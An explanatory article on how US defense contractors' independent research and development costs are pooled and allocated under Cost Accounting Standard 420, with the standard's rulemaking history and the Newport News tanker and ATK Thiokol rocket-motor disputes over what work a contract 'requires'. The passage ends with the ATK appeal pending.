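# Defense contractors' independent research and development under Cost Accounting Standard 420, and its use as a model for verifying AI safety spending

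## What independent research and development is and why the Pentagon pays for it

Independent research and development (IR&D) is research that a US defense contractor chooses to do without a grant to sponsor it or a contract that requires it. The contractor pays for the work as it goes, then recovers part of the cost as overhead on its government contracts. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War) has supported contractors' research this way since the mid-20th century, and the sums run to billions of dollars a year.

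Raytheon's latest radars use gallium nitride chips, integrated circuits for microwave signals that grew out of independent research. The example comes from *Defense Science and Technology* (2020), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The study's other examples include a Northrop Grumman missile, General Dynamics radios and L3Harris antennas for small satellites.

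### From the laboratory to the government's bill

Suppose a project like Raytheon's costs $4 million in a year, mostly for engineers' time and materials. If a contract had called for the chips, these would be direct costs, which the company can tie to one contract and charge to it. No contract did, so the $4 million is an indirect cost, which the company spreads over several contracts, as it does the cost of its legal department. The company combines it with the cost of its other independent projects in a cost pool, a group of indirect costs that it divides by a single method. It divides the pool using an allocation base, a measure of each contract's share of the year's activity. For independent research, this is normally the same base used for general and administrative expense, the cost of running a business unit as a whole. Cost Accounting Standard 420 (CAS 420) contains the detailed rules.

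Suppose the pool is $40 million and the contracts in the base cost $1 billion over the year. Each contract is then charged four cents for independent research per dollar of its own cost. If $700 million of the base is Pentagon work, Pentagon contracts are charged $28 million of the pool, including $2.8 million for the chips. The remaining $12 million is allocated to commercial contracts, and the company recovers it only if the prices on those contracts cover it. If commercial work then doubles from $300 million to $600 million while the research projects and budget stay the same, the Pentagon's portion falls to about $21.5 million.

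The Pentagon therefore reimburses independent research as a share of the contractor's overhead. According to GAO, the amount depends on how much of the contractor's business comes from the Pentagon and on the indirect cost rates the two sides negotiate. Unlike with a grant, no official reviews a proposal for the chips and awards a sum to develop them. The money also doesn't come only from research budgets. Independent research is an indirect cost on many kinds of contracts, so the appropriation that buys a finished weapon may also pay for some research on something unrelated.

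Whether the company collects the $28 million depends on the type of contract. Under a cost-type contract, the government pays the costs the contractor incurs, including the contract's share of overhead. Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays an agreed price regardless of what the work costs. A company that wants to stay in business sets that price high enough to help cover its research. But if it spends more than planned after the price is set, the extra reduces its profit.

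Large contractors negotiate forward pricing rates with the government. These are overhead rates for future work, and they include the cost of the independent research the contractors expect to do. Contractors use the rates in their proposals, and government negotiators use them to evaluate those proposals. After the year ends, a contractor has six months to submit what it actually spent. The two sides then negotiate final rates, which determine how much indirect cost the government reimburses for that year. Officials told GAO that they have up to seven years from the final submission to agree on the rates.

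A cost has to pass several tests before any of this applies to it, and three words recur in all the rules: allowable, allocable and reasonable. They are not parallel. Allowable is the verdict, and it means that the government may pay. A cost earns that verdict only if it is reasonable and allocable, follows the Cost Accounting Standards where they apply and accepted accounting practice otherwise, fits the terms of the contract, and escapes the specific exclusions in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules. (Whether a given project qualifies is a further question, with rules of its own.)

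A cost is reasonable if it does not exceed what a prudent person would spend in running a competitive business. It is allocable to a contract if the contractor incurred it specifically for that contract, or if it benefits both that contract and other work and the contractor can split it in reasonable proportion to the benefit. A cost is also allocable if it is necessary to the overall operation of the business, even if nobody can show a direct relationship to any particular contract.

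Independent research seems to depend heavily on that last provision, since work on chips for a future radar does little for whatever the company is delivering this year. GAO's 1975 study *Contractors' Independent Research And Development Program* noted that current-year contracts bear the costs of benefits that arrive in future years. The general tests don't depend on whether the research succeeded or was the best use of the money, so an auditor can find a failed project allowable.

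Several government bodies handle these costs along the way:

- The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) employs most of the administrative contracting officers, the officials who negotiate overhead rates with contractors and decide what to do about disputed costs.
- The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) audits contractors' projected and actual costs and advises those officers; DCAA puts the number of contractors it oversees at about 9,000.
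- The Defense Technical Information Center (DTIC) runs the database in which larger contractors must report their independent projects.
- The Cost Accounting Standards Board issues the standards themselves, and DCAA will lose its place there in January 2028 under a recent act of Congress, as Reynolds, in *DCAA Annual Report to Congress*, a note for the consultancy HKA, points out.

### Three ways to pay for the same research

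The Pentagon could have obtained the same chips in other ways, such as by ordering them through contracted research and development, in which the government writes the objectives into a contract and pays for the work from its research budget. This is the main way the Pentagon gets new technology from outside.

Raytheon could also have paid for everything itself. Companies fund some research from their own capital and look for their return in higher profit margins later. Most such research in the defense industry takes place at companies that also have commercial divisions. The government pays nothing toward it through overhead. Tim DiNapoli, the GAO director in charge of the 2020 study, said in the GAO podcast *How does Industry-Led Independent Research and Development Fit into DOD Planning?* (2020) that contractors give the Pentagon no visibility into it.

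Independent research falls between the other two. The company picks the project, as it does when it spends its own capital, but the government ends up bearing part of the cost. In 1975, GAO described a defense contractor's independent research as the same activity that commercial firms use to develop new products. The boundaries depend more on accounting than on science, so the same work by the same engineer could fall into any of the three categories, depending on who asked for it and which account her hours are charged to. Companies have a reason to care how a project is classified, because the classification decides who pays.

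Companies also incur bid and proposal costs, which come from preparing, submitting and supporting bids for contracts, whether or not they win them. The same engineers often do both this work and independent research, and the research gradually becomes bid preparation as they turn a general capability into an offer to a particular customer. CAS 420 covers the costs of both. Before 1971, the government limited how much independent research it would accept from a contractor but generally put no limit on technical work for bids. GAO observed that this gave contractors an incentive to label their research as bid preparation. From January 1971, larger companies had ceilings on both.

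### How much money is involved

GAO put the Pentagon's reimbursements for independent research at about $4 billion to $5 billion a year in 2020. They grew by an average of about 12 percent a year between 2014 and 2018, while the science and technology funding that the Pentagon directs itself grew by about 5 percent. DiNapoli put that funding at about $15 billion a year, so the reimbursements, which went to projects contractors chose, equaled roughly 30 percent of it. The comparison is loose because independent research also includes later development work.

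The latest official figure is larger and measures something different, the costs that contractors were allowed to charge. DCAA's *Report to Congress on FY 2024 Activities* (2025) puts these allowable costs for fiscal year 2023 at $7.87 billion for independent research and development and $4.11 billion for bids and proposals, or 5.4 and 2.8 percent of the contractors' total indirect costs. Congress required DCAA to report these numbers, and a January 2023 rule incorporated that provision into the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement*.

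The $7.87 billion is what the contractors spent before the cost was divided among their customers, and it covers only contractors that itemized these costs in their annual submissions. The first makes it too high as an estimate of the Pentagon's bill and the second makes it too low, so it doesn't show that the bill has nearly doubled since 2020. The 1975 study allows a rough check because it reports both what major defense contractors spent on independent research and bids and the Pentagon's share. That share was $325 million of $625 million in 1963, $609 million of $1,157 million in 1968, and $787 million of $1,578 million in 1973, close to half each time. Half of $7.87 billion is a little under $4 billion, which is near GAO's range, but the ratio is fifty years old and included bid costs, so I would not put much weight on it.

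Reynolds notes that DCAA released its next annual report in April 2026, but his summary includes only audit totals. For scale, the Congressional Research Service (2024) puts the Pentagon's enacted budget for research, development, test and evaluation at $152.3 billion in fiscal year 2024.

### Why the government pays, and the case against

The first military cost principles, from 1949, made general research unallowable unless a contract specifically provided for it, though many defense contractors had contracts that did and recovered all of their costs. The 1959 principles introduced the term "independent research and development" and made independent research generally allowable. They allowed development costs only if the work related directly to product lines for which the government had contracts.

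The Pentagon has mainly argued that it will get the most advanced equipment promptly only if contractors do technical work that they conceive and direct themselves. Companies also do independent research to be technically able to compete for the next contract, and a government that wants several capable bidders has some interest in keeping them capable.

Another argument is that research is a normal cost of staying in business. Anyone who buys a commercial product pays for the maker's research in the price, so a customer that reimburses a company's costs but excludes research is asking for better terms than commercial buyers get. This seems right, but it justifies paying only for some research and doesn't establish how much. In a commercial market, price competition limits research spending to what the company needs to survive. Much defense work has no such competition, and the final price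 is based on actual costs. GAO described the special controls on independent research as the Pentagon's substitute for price competition.

Critics have long objected that the government pays for research it does not choose. In the Senate debate on the defense bill for fiscal year 1974, Senator William Proxmire proposed cutting the money available for independent research and bids by 50 percent. He withdrew the amendment on the understanding that GAO would study the program, and he and Senator Thomas McIntyre sent GAO 22 questions about the program's assumptions and justification.

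GAO asked officials and companies about other ways to fund this research. Congress could give it its own budget line and have agencies contract for it directly. Agencies could pay through overhead only when a project benefited the particular contract, which would exclude most of what independent research is for. They could also treat it as an element of profit or reimburse it by formula. GAO ultimately supported a version of the existing system, in which the government would recognize independent research as a necessary cost of doing business and pay for projects with a potential relationship to an agency's work. It also recommended that Congress state why the government was paying for the research, how much it should pay and how much control it should have over the work.

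Contractors have limited freedom in choosing their research because the Pentagon is often their main or only customer, and a company that spends its research budget on things the Pentagon will never buy hurts itself. In 2020, GAO described a natural feedback loop in which contractors look to the Pentagon to learn its needs and the Pentagon looks to contractors to learn about their progress. This feedback affects the direction of the research much more than the amount, and it works only if information travels both ways. In a 2010 memorandum, the Pentagon acknowledged that it lacked sufficient insight into the projects and into how far its reimbursements had improved military capabilities.

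## How Cost Accounting Standard 420 collects costs by project and spreads them over contracts

In the 1970s, the Pentagon's share of a research project's cost depended partly on how the contractor chose to divide its research costs among contracts. Contractors divided them by sales, cost of sales, several versions of cost input (the costs a business puts into its work over a year), direct labor dollars, hours worked or headcount. The Cost Accounting Standards Board found this variety in disclosure statements, the documents in which large contractors describe their accounting methods to the government, and issued CAS 420 in September 1979 to make the methods more uniform. GovCWiki's *Preambles to Cost Accounting Standard 420* (1979) contains the Board's reasoning.

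The choice of allocation base can shift a lot of cost from one contract to another. Suppose a company has two contracts that each cost $100 million over the year. One is a commercial contract whose cost is mostly purchased parts and includes $20 million of labor. The other is a cost-type defense contract with $60 million of labor. If the company divides an $8 million research pool by total cost, each contract bears $4 million. If it divides the pool by labor, the defense contract bears $6 million and the commercial contract bears $2 million.

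Congress had also been complaining about the size of the program for years. In 1978 the government reimbursed about $1.2 billion in independent research and bid costs to the 90 companies large enough to need advance agreements, which set a ceiling on each company's recovery before the year began. The National Research Council's *The DOD-NASA Independent Research and Development Program* (1981) gives a similar total for the Pentagon and NASA in fiscal year 1979, with $697 million for independent research and $522 million for bids.

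Many companies told the Board that a separate standard was unnecessary because CAS 403 already covered the allocation of home-office expenses and CAS 410 covered general and administrative expense. The Board replied that without one it would have to amend both, and that neither contractors nor officials should have to search several standards for the rules on one kind of cost. It could also point to an earlier GAO study of problems in assigning costs to government contracts. GAO had grouped independent research, bids and economic planning as one subject, which produced more reported problems than any of the other 22.

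The Board circulated a draft in 1977, which drew 73 responses, and published proposals in July 1978 and May 1979, which drew 63 and 46. Several of its most important decisions were deletions it made after reading these responses. The standard took effect on March 15, 1980. Staats, the Board's chairman, reminded Congress in his testimony, *Cost Accounting Standards Board Budget Estimates for Fiscal Year 1981*, that the standards had the force of law. A later board reissued the standards, and the rules below come from that version, *Cost Accounting Standards* (1992). These rules bind only contractors above certain thresholds.

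### What goes into the cost of a project

CAS 420 requires a company to collect the costs of each independent research project and each bid separately before combining them in a pool. Without this step, a company could report a research pool of $28 million and nobody outside it could tell what the money had bought.

One company told the Board that it kept its own costs by project but was certain that some small contractors lacked the systems to do so. The Board's staff had visited more than 50 contractors and found that all of them already kept costs by project. This is good evidence that the rule required little change from the firms in the program, though the Board chose which contractors to visit and may not have included the smallest ones.

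The Board made the rules more practical in two ways. When individual efforts are too small to be material, a company may combine them, as long as it keeps research and bids separate. For example, a business unit that submits many cheap bids can collect them in a single project. CAS 420 sets no dollar threshold for what is material, so the company and the government have to agree on one. A company also doesn't need to record overhead project by project if doing so would not change the pools.

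A project's cost has two parts. The first is whatever the company would charge directly to a contract if it did the same work for a customer in similar circumstances, usually materials and engineers' time. The second is the overhead related to that work, such as the cost of running the engineering department.

A company must classify a project's costs as direct or indirect in the same way it classifies similar costs on its contracts. In an example from the standard, an engineering department normally puts typing in its overhead pool, but assigns several typists full time to a proposal and charges their hours to it. This breaks the rule, even though the typists did nothing else, because the department doesn't charge typing directly to contracts. Under the general principle in CAS 402, costs incurred for the same purpose in like circumstances must be either all direct or all indirect. Otherwise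 the proposal would bear the cost of its own typists plus, through overhead, a share of the cost of other typists.

In the 1960s, it was unsettled whether research costs should include overhead. The National Research Council describes agreements from that period in which the government recognized only part of a contractor's research costs. Contractors that left overhead out of those costs usually got 50 percent, and others could expect 75 percent. Two companies could therefore report different costs for identical work, and the government tried to correct for the difference with a rough discount. In 1970, well before CAS 420, the Pentagon told Congress that it would require major contractors to apply overhead to research and bids. CAS 420 kept that treatment.

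The cost of a project excludes the general and administrative expense of the business unit that does the work. An early draft would have included it. Companies objected that research, like general management, benefits the business as a whole, so it made no sense to add general and administrative expense to research costs. One commentator favored including it, arguing that a company that must account for each project separately is treating the project like a contract, and contract costs include general and administrative expense. Some wanted an exception for central research laboratories. The Board agreed with the companies and said that nobody had given it criteria for an exception.

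Within a single segment, this exclusion has little effect on who pays. The company spreads both pools over the same base, so a dollar moved from one to the other is charged to the same contracts in the same proportions. The exclusion does lower the reported cost of research. It also mattered more in 1979, when an added dollar in the research pool could push a company over its ceiling, and the company could not recover the excess.

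### Projects that involve more than one segment

Much of CAS 420 deals with large companies, where one division's engineers may work on another division's idea. A segment is a division or subsidiary that reports to a home office, and a home office manages two or more segments.

When one segment works for another, the company transfers the cost to the home office if the work is part of the performing segment's own research or bid project. The transferred cost excludes general and administrative expense, and the home office divides it among the segments that benefit. If the work isn't part of such a project, the performing segment treats it like work for any other customer, adding general and administrative expense and charging the full cost to the segment that requested it.

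A company with six operating segments and a research laboratory would use both methods. If the laboratory helps the radar division with a project, it charges that division the full cost, including a share of the laboratory's administrative costs. For research that serves the company as a whole, the laboratory leaves out its administrative costs and sends the remaining cost to the home office, which spreads it over all seven segments, including the laboratory.

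Many contractors objected, saying it was contradictory to exclude general and administrative expense from research but add it when one division did work for another. They also pointed out that the addition would use up part of their ceilings, so the same allowance would pay for less research. The Board recognized the objection but said it had to decide the allocation on other grounds. Its standards treated segments as separate units with their own customers, including sister divisions that ordered work.

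The Board dropped a phrase that made the treatment depend on whether the performing segment "has an interest" in the project, after commentators complained that nobody could apply such a test objectively. It is easier to check whether the work belongs to one of the segment's own projects, because the company should have a record of them.

The home office then divides its own pool, charging projects that it can identify with particular segments to those segments. In one of the standard's examples, research in one of a company's ten segments benefits that segment and two others. The company divides the cost among the three according to benefit and charges nothing to the other seven. Two commentators wanted to allow charges to particular segments only where the identification was clear and exclusive, but the Board thought that too restrictive.

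A company allocates the costs of its other home-office projects to all segments, using the same base as for its residual expenses, which CAS 403 defines as the costs of managing the organization as a whole. In May 1979 the Board proposed cost input as the only permissible base. Most commentators preferred the base they already used for residual expenses, and the Board agreed because that base also represents the segments' total activity.

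CAS 420 also permits a special allocation when a segment gets significantly more or less benefit from the research than its share of the base implies. The company and the government may agree on a different amount for that segment. The company then removes that amount from the pool and the segment's data from the base, so the remaining segments divide only the remaining cost.

When a project benefits several segments of a company, the segment performing it may charge the others directly instead of passing the cost through the home office, provided that the result is substantially the same.

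### From the pool to the contracts

A segment's pool contains the cost of its own projects and its share of the home office's project costs. The segment divides this pool among its contracts on the same base it uses for general and administrative expense. The Board had first proposed that everyone use total cost input as the base. Most commentators objected, and the Board came to agree that research and general management have similar relationships to a contract.

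Suppose segment A has a base of $800 million, made up of $500 million of cost-type defense contracts, $200 million of fixed-price defense contracts and $100 million of commercial work. It spends $20 million on its own projects. The home office also runs a $12 million project that benefits segments A and B, and the company allocates $8 million of the cost to A and $4 million to B in proportion to the benefit each receives. A's pool is therefore $28 million, and its rate is $28 million divided by $800 million, or 3.5 percent.

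| Segment A's contracts | Base | Research charge at 3.5% | How the company recovers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-type defense | $500 million | $17.5 million | Reimbursement at the final rate |
| Fixed-price defense | $200 million | $7 million | The price already negotiated |
| Commercial | $100 million | $3.5 million | The price customers pay |

If the costs are allowable, the government reimburses the $17.5 million, subject to any limits in the contracts, even if the company had forecast a different amount. The company can't bill anyone for the $7 million, because it agreed on the prices of its fixed-price contracts earlier, when the year's research rate was only an estimate. If the estimate was 3 percent, those prices included about $6 million for research, and the company loses $1 million of profit when the actual charge is $7 million. If the actual rate had been 2.5 percent, it would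 have kept an extra $1 million. A company that bid very low to win the work may not recover any of its research costs on those contracts.

The company still has to allocate $7 million to the fixed-price contracts, even if their prices cover less. Otherwise it could move the uncovered $1 million to its cost-type contracts, where the government would reimburse it. CAS 401 also requires a contractor to estimate costs in its proposals by the same practices it later uses to record them, so it can't price a contract with one pool and base and then charge costs with another.

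By the same numbers, the company charges about 62 cents of each additional research dollar to cost-type defense contracts. It has to cover the other 38 cents through its prices or out of profit, which gives it some reason to control its research spending, and a stronger one the more fixed-price and commercial work it has.

Special allocations are possible here too, but they need the government's agreement because they can shift costs onto defense contracts. Suppose the $100 million of commercial work is a single contract, and the company persuades the contracting officer that the contract benefits little from the research and should bear only $500,000. The company removes the $500,000 from the pool and the $100 million from the base. Defense contracts then bear the other $27.5 million, at a rate of about 3.93 percent. Their share rises by $3 million, although the company's research spending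 hasn't changed.

The National Research Council thought that CAS 420 mostly prescribed procedures already in the Pentagon's regulations. The council identified differences in the treatment of work between segments, the transfer of shared projects to the home office and the required use of the general and administrative base. The standard made practice more uniform without requiring contractors to learn a new way of accounting for research.

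### Why the cost of a project does not follow its product

The Board's criterion for allocation is the "beneficial or causal relationship" between research and contracts. Applied strictly, this criterion favors dividing costs more finely than the Board chose to. If a segment makes both radios and missiles and spends $10 million on a new radio, the cost is much more closely related to the radio contracts than to the missile contracts. In May 1979, the Board proposed allocating costs to product lines where it could identify such a connection.

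The Pentagon had already tried this for development costs under its 1959 cost principles. By August 1961, according to the National Research Council, officials had to open a case on how to define a product line. A Pentagon study group reported the following year that the rigid allocation procedures often didn't fit the circumstances, particularly in decentralized companies and where product lines were unclear.

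In its comments to the Board, the Department of Defense described "endless arguments with contractors" over product lines. The two sides seldom agreed, and they usually settled by defining a line so broadly that it included all the work in the plant. Allocating costs by product line therefore produced the same result as using a plant-wide base, although it was supposed to be more precise. The department expected this to happen again.

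The Board's staff also asked companies about borrowing a definition from the Federal Trade Commission, which collected business statistics by line of business. All the companies thought the definition was unsuitable, mainly because the Commission's lines cut across company segments, while the Board's method allocated costs within segments. Another company sent the Board a large estimate of the cost of complying with the standard, based on the product-line requirement.

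The Board removed the requirement. The department's evidence was the most persuasive part of the case because it came from about a decade of applying the rule. It shows that officials and contractors couldn't agree on a workable boundary, but not that the benefits of research are spread evenly over a plant. CAS 420 accepts some inaccuracy to avoid those disputes, so the missile contracts will pay for part of the radio unless the company and the government agree on a special allocation.

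### Why there is no single pool for the whole company

One commentator wanted to put all of a company's independent research costs into one pool at the home office and spread them over the entire business. The commentator argued that a division that sells almost everything to the government can pass on most of its research costs, so its managers have little reason to reject a project that is frivolous or of doubtful military use. If the company's commercial divisions had to bear part of the cost, someone inside the company would have a reason to object.

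Suppose the company in the earlier example has no other segments, and segment B has no projects of its own and a base of $400 million, all of it commercial. Under CAS 420, defense contracts bear $24.5 million of the company's $32 million of research. If the company instead used one pool and one rate over the combined $1.2 billion base, they would bear about $18.7 million. Segment B's share would rise from $4 million to about $10.7 million, even though its benefit from the research would be the same.

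The commentator's proposal would not always save the government money. If segment B then spent $20 million developing a consumer product, the single pool would grow to $52 million. Defense contracts would bear about $30.3 million of that, so the Pentagon would pay for part of a product it had no use for. Under the segment-level rule, the Pentagon's share would remain $24.5 million.

Early in their research, the Board's staff considered a company-wide pool. They found that it was not unusual for a project to benefit only one segment or a small group of segments, or to arise from their needs. The Board therefore decided that it could identify the relationship between research and contracts more accurately below the company level. The costs of projects that serve the whole company are still allocated to every segment.

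This is a good answer to who benefits, but it doesn't address the commentator's worry about frivolous projects. Allocating costs by benefit charges a useless project to the division that wanted it, and if that division works mainly for the government on cost-type contracts, the government will pay most of the cost. In 1979 the Pentagon relied on other controls for this problem, including ceilings on recovery and a requirement that projects have a potential relationship to a military function.

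### Why research costs normally stay in the year of the spending

Under CAS 420, a company must charge bid costs and independent research costs to the accounting period in which it incurs them. It may assign research costs to another period only where other laws or regulations permit.

Deferral would move the cost to the later contracts that benefit from the work. Suppose segment A's $20 million project leads to a product that it will sell over the following five years, and the company could charge $4 million in each of those years. This year's pool would fall from $28 million to $8 million, and the rate from 3.5 percent to 1 percent. A 1942 guide to military contract costs, known as the Green Book and quoted by the National Research Council, already allowed companies to spread research costs at a steady rate because the benefits arrived over several years.

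The Board's May 1979 proposal would have provided for deferring the costs of development work that met specific criteria. Several respondents said this conflicted with Statement No. 2 of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that sets US financial-reporting rules. Under that statement, companies expense research and development costs in the current period. One respondent said his company would not defer its costs even if the standard permitted it.

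The Board did not accept that the statement settled the matter. Financial-reporting rules are for investors and others outside the company, while contract costing determines how much each customer pays. A company can reasonably report a cost one way to its shareholders and another way to the Pentagon, as long as it can reconcile the two.

Most commentators liked the idea of deferral, as long as each contractor could choose whether to use it. The Board refused to allow that choice because Congress had created the Board to make accounting uniform and consistent. A free choice could also let a company hold back its costs until a year in which it had more cost-type work, and so recover more of them.

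Many commentators criticized the Board's tests for which development costs a company should defer, but they could not suggest objective replacements. Industry representatives, an accounting association and a government agency recommended leaving existing practice alone until the Board could deal with the whole subject in one standard. The Board took this advice, leaving agencies free to continue using their own rules on deferral, and promised further research.

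Staats told Congress that a project on product development costs was in progress. He said most commentators wanted companies to account for those costs separately, under different criteria from those for independent research. The current *Cost Accounting Standards* include no standard for these costs.

The Board has since moved much closer to financial-reporting rules. The law now requires it to conform its standards to generally accepted accounting principles where practicable. In August 2026 it rescinded four standards (Crowell & Moring, *CAS Board Publishes Final Rule Rescinding CAS 404, 408, 409, and 411*). The following month it published a rule rescinding a fifth, CAS 407, reasoning that the accounting principles now covered most of the same matter. That rule, the Cost Accounting Standards Board's *Conformance of Cost Accounting Standards to Generally Accepted Accounting Principles*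 (2026), does not change CAS 420.

CAS 420 was not among the seven standards that the Board selected in 2019 as candidates for this treatment, according to a Law360 article by Styles. The Board saw little opportunity to conform the other twelve, which include its standards on cost allocation. Financial-reporting rules can determine in which year a company recognizes a research expense, but not how much of it is allocated to a particular contract.

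## The line between independent research and work a contract already requires

CAS 420 allocates the costs in a company's research pool, so the company first has to decide which costs belong there. The definition is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *31.205-18 Independent research and development and bid and proposal costs*, and CAS 420 repeats its key words. The definition excludes work that a grant sponsors or a contract requires, and it limits independent research to four areas.

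Independent research and development covers four broad areas. Basic research is meant to produce knowledge for its own sake, and applied research is meant to exploit scientific discoveries and advance the state of the art. Development uses technical knowledge to design and test a potential new or improved product to meet specific performance requirements. Concept studies are meant to identify desirable new systems or modifications. Studying how gallium nitride behaves at high power would be applied research, and designing a particular radar chip for sale would be development, but a company can recover the cost of either on the same terms.

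Some engineering falls outside all four areas. A company can't count work on factory methods it doesn't intend to sell, or a subcontractor's work done only to create a second source for an existing product. Technical data that engineers prepare specifically to support a bid belongs with bid costs. The law firm Schwabe's *Part 31* (2025) shows that the section kept its number and title when the government overhauled the regulation in 2025.

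Companies and the government have fought mostly over the exclusion for work that a contract requires.

### What a wrong classification is worth

As before, segment A has a $28 million research pool and an $800 million base. Suppose its engineers do $5 million of design work required by a fixed-price defense contract, but the company charges their time to the research pool. The base shrinks by $5 million because the work no longer counts as a cost of that contract.

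| | Charged to the contract | Charged to the research pool |
|---|---|---|
| Research pool | $28 million | $33 million |
| Base | $800 million | $795 million |
| Research rate | 3.5% | 4.15% |
| Research charge to cost-type defense contracts | $17.5 million | $20.75 million |
| Research charge to fixed-price defense contracts | $7 million | $8.1 million |
| Research charge to commercial contracts | $3.5 million | $4.15 million |

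The company spends the same amount in both columns, and its fixed-price and commercial revenue doesn't change. But the government reimburses about $3.25 million more on the cost-type contracts, all of it extra profit. The true gain would be slightly larger because the company spreads general and administrative expense over the same reduced base.

How much a company can gain this way depends on its mix of contracts. If nine-tenths of segment A's base were cost-type work, the same $5 million would bring in about $4.7 million. With the original mix, if the company owed the design work under a cost-type contract, it would lose about $2 million by moving the work to the pool, because the government would have paid for all of it as a direct cost. The temptation is therefore strongest for a company that owes work at a fixed price and can charge much of the expense to cost-type contracts.

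Nothing in the pool would look odd, because the company would record the $5 million under its own project number and the project's accounts would show engineers doing real development work. Someone would have to compare the work with the contract to find the error.

Whether work counts as independent research also affects who may use the results. According to an article from the law firm Hogan Lovells (2006), independent research counts as a private expense, so the government gets no license to the resulting data even if it reimbursed part of the cost. The government gets a free license to inventions that a company first conceives or gets working while performing a government contract. A contractor that moves government-contract work into its research pool may therefore keep rights that it would otherwise have to share.

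### What "required" means

Suppose a fixed-price contract calls for a radar that doesn't exist yet but never mentions designing one. The definition of independent research and development excludes work "required in the performance of a contract." Contractors have generally argued that this phrase covers only the work the contract specifies, so the company may charge the design to its research pool. The government has generally argued that it covers whatever the company has to do to deliver the radar, which makes the design a cost of the contract.

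The phrase dates from 1971. Federal judges Ellis, in *United States v. Newport News Shipbuilding, Inc.* (2003), and Bryson, in *ATK Thiokol, Inc. v. United States* (2010), reviewed its history and drew different conclusions.

Before 1971, the rules excluded from independent research only work that a contract or grant sponsored. The Pentagon committee in charge of the procurement rules proposed to also exclude work "in support of" a contract. Industry representatives objected that this was too broad, and the committee substituted the present wording. It explained that any work a company must do to fulfill a contract's requirements is a cost of that contract. Industry then asked the committee to limit the exclusion to work "specifically required by contract provisions," and the committee refused. Later the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, asked the committee to expressly cover implicit requirements,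 but it again kept its wording.

Ellis took industry's defeat as support for the broad reading. Bryson pointed out that the Comptroller General had lost too and called the history inconclusive. Bryson's account is more complete, although the committee's explanation sounds more like the government's position.

The agencies also disagreed with each other. In a 1974 report that Ellis discusses, GAO criticized the engine maker Pratt & Whitney for charging the design of commercial aircraft engines to independent research when it already had contracts to deliver the engines. GAO argued that research stops being independent once a company contracts to deliver something it hasn't developed yet. The Navy accepted that interpretation but said the charges were proper because the work went beyond what the existing orders required.

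By 1977, contractors were refusing to certify that their research programs contained no implicitly required work, because they thought "implicitly" could cover almost anything. GAO wanted the rule to use the word anyway. The Pentagon agreed with the contractors and proposed waiting for a new study of the definition, but the definition was never clarified.

### The Newport News tankers

Newport News Shipbuilding builds and overhauls nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines. In the mid-1990s it earned between 85 and 99 percent of its yearly revenue from the Navy, mostly on contracts that reimbursed its costs. It was also trying to return to commercial shipbuilding with a double-hulled oil tanker called the Double Eagle.

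In May 1994 the company signed a letter of intent with Eletson, a Greek shipping company, to negotiate the sale of four tankers at $36 million each. One of its own estimates from about that time showed a loss at that price, even with $8 million in federal funding and various savings. That estimate included 120,000 hours of engineering for the first ship. A budget from May 1995, seven months after the companies signed the contracts, included only 10,000.

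Newport News charged most of the design work to an independent research project. It said it was designing a class of tankers for the whole market and charged Eletson's contracts for the work specific to Eletson's ships. It did the same for a second customer, Van Ommeren, which ordered five tankers and wanted them faster. Newport News estimated in an internal memo that the redesign for Van Ommeren would take more than 86,000 engineering hours, but it budgeted 10,000 for the first ship and noted that it would charge the detailed design to independent research.

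By the government's count, the company charged about 1.64 million hours of design and engineering to research and about 217,000 hours, or 12 percent of the total, directly to the nine ships. The company's expert gave similar totals, but the two sides disagreed about what the hours were for. The dispute involved about $74 million, most of which the Navy had paid through overhead.

The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly submit false bills to it. Ellis adopted the broad reading because the regulation excludes work required "in the performance of" a contract, which he thought plainly covered more than work required "by" one. Under his reading, a shipbuilder can design a new radio antenna as independent research until it signs a contract for a ship that will carry the antenna. After that, any further design work on the antenna is a contract cost,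 even if every later ship in the class will use the same one.

Ellis also worried that if only work named in a contract counted as required, a shipbuilder and its commercial customer could list a finished ship as the deliverable, leave out the design, and let the Navy pay for the design work. Newport News also argued that work needed for several contracts wasn't required by "a" contract. Ellis replied that the company had signed four contracts with four Eletson affiliates for four ships but could as easily have signed one, and that it made no sense for the answer to depend on that choice.

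He also rejected the argument that a contractor could keep required work in the research pool because it might help win later sales. A Maryland court had rejected the same argument in 1995, in a case about a target missile built by Martin Marietta, noting that research nearly always benefits some other project.

The tanker case was a poor test of the broad reading, though, because the contracts expressly required Newport News to "design, construct, equip and complete" the ships, and the Eletson price expressly included the cost of basic designs. Ellis himself doubted that most of the charges would have been proper under the narrow reading. Some, such as the cost of design work before the contracts, might have been proper under either reading, and he left those for trial.

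He also left open whether the company knew its bills were false or recklessly disregarded the possibility. In 1995 it had hired William Keevan of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to review its practice. Keevan testified that he had approved the practice after checking whether the design work was in the contract's statement of work, in its price or among its deliverables. His firm was more cautious in an outline it prepared at the time. It called the approach "theoretically appropriate" but noted that the word "design" in the Eletson contract supported the government's position, and it suggested that the company consider disclosing its approach. Arthur Andersen never issued a written report.

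A jury might have decided which version to believe, but Ellis ruled from the bench in July 2003 and the parties settled the next month. Newport News agreed to pay $60 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Northrop Grumman to Pay $80 Million for Overcharging the U.S* (2003). (Northrop Grumman had bought the shipyard in 2001.)

### The ATK Thiokol rocket motor

ATK Thiokol made the Castor IVA-XL, a solid rocket motor that straps onto a launch vehicle for extra thrust. In 1995, while closing the plant that built it, the company concluded the motor had a market and would sell better if upgraded. It marketed the upgraded version to McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed Martin and the US Air Force, among others.

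Mitsubishi Heavy Industries became interested in ATK's motors in 1996. It was willing to pay to adapt them to Japanese launch vehicles but refused to pay for the general upgrade. ATK began the upgrade in July 1997, a month after Mitsubishi signed a statement of work for the improved motor. The final contract, signed in October 1998, set prices for each motor and for fitting it to the vehicle but included no payment for the upgrade.

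ATK charged the upgrade to independent research and told the government so in 1997. Its written practice was to treat research as indirect unless a contract specifically required it, a contract paid for it, or it had no foreseeable benefit beyond a single contract or other use. Pentagon officials had reviewed this practice several times since 1990 and found that it met the rules. But in March 1999 a contracting officer gave notice that he would disallow the cost because ATK couldn't have supplied Mitsubishi without the upgrade.

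ATK won at trial in 2005. The court held that whether a contract requires a cost depends on what the parties intended (Mondaq, 2005). The government appealed, relying heavily on Ellis's opinion.

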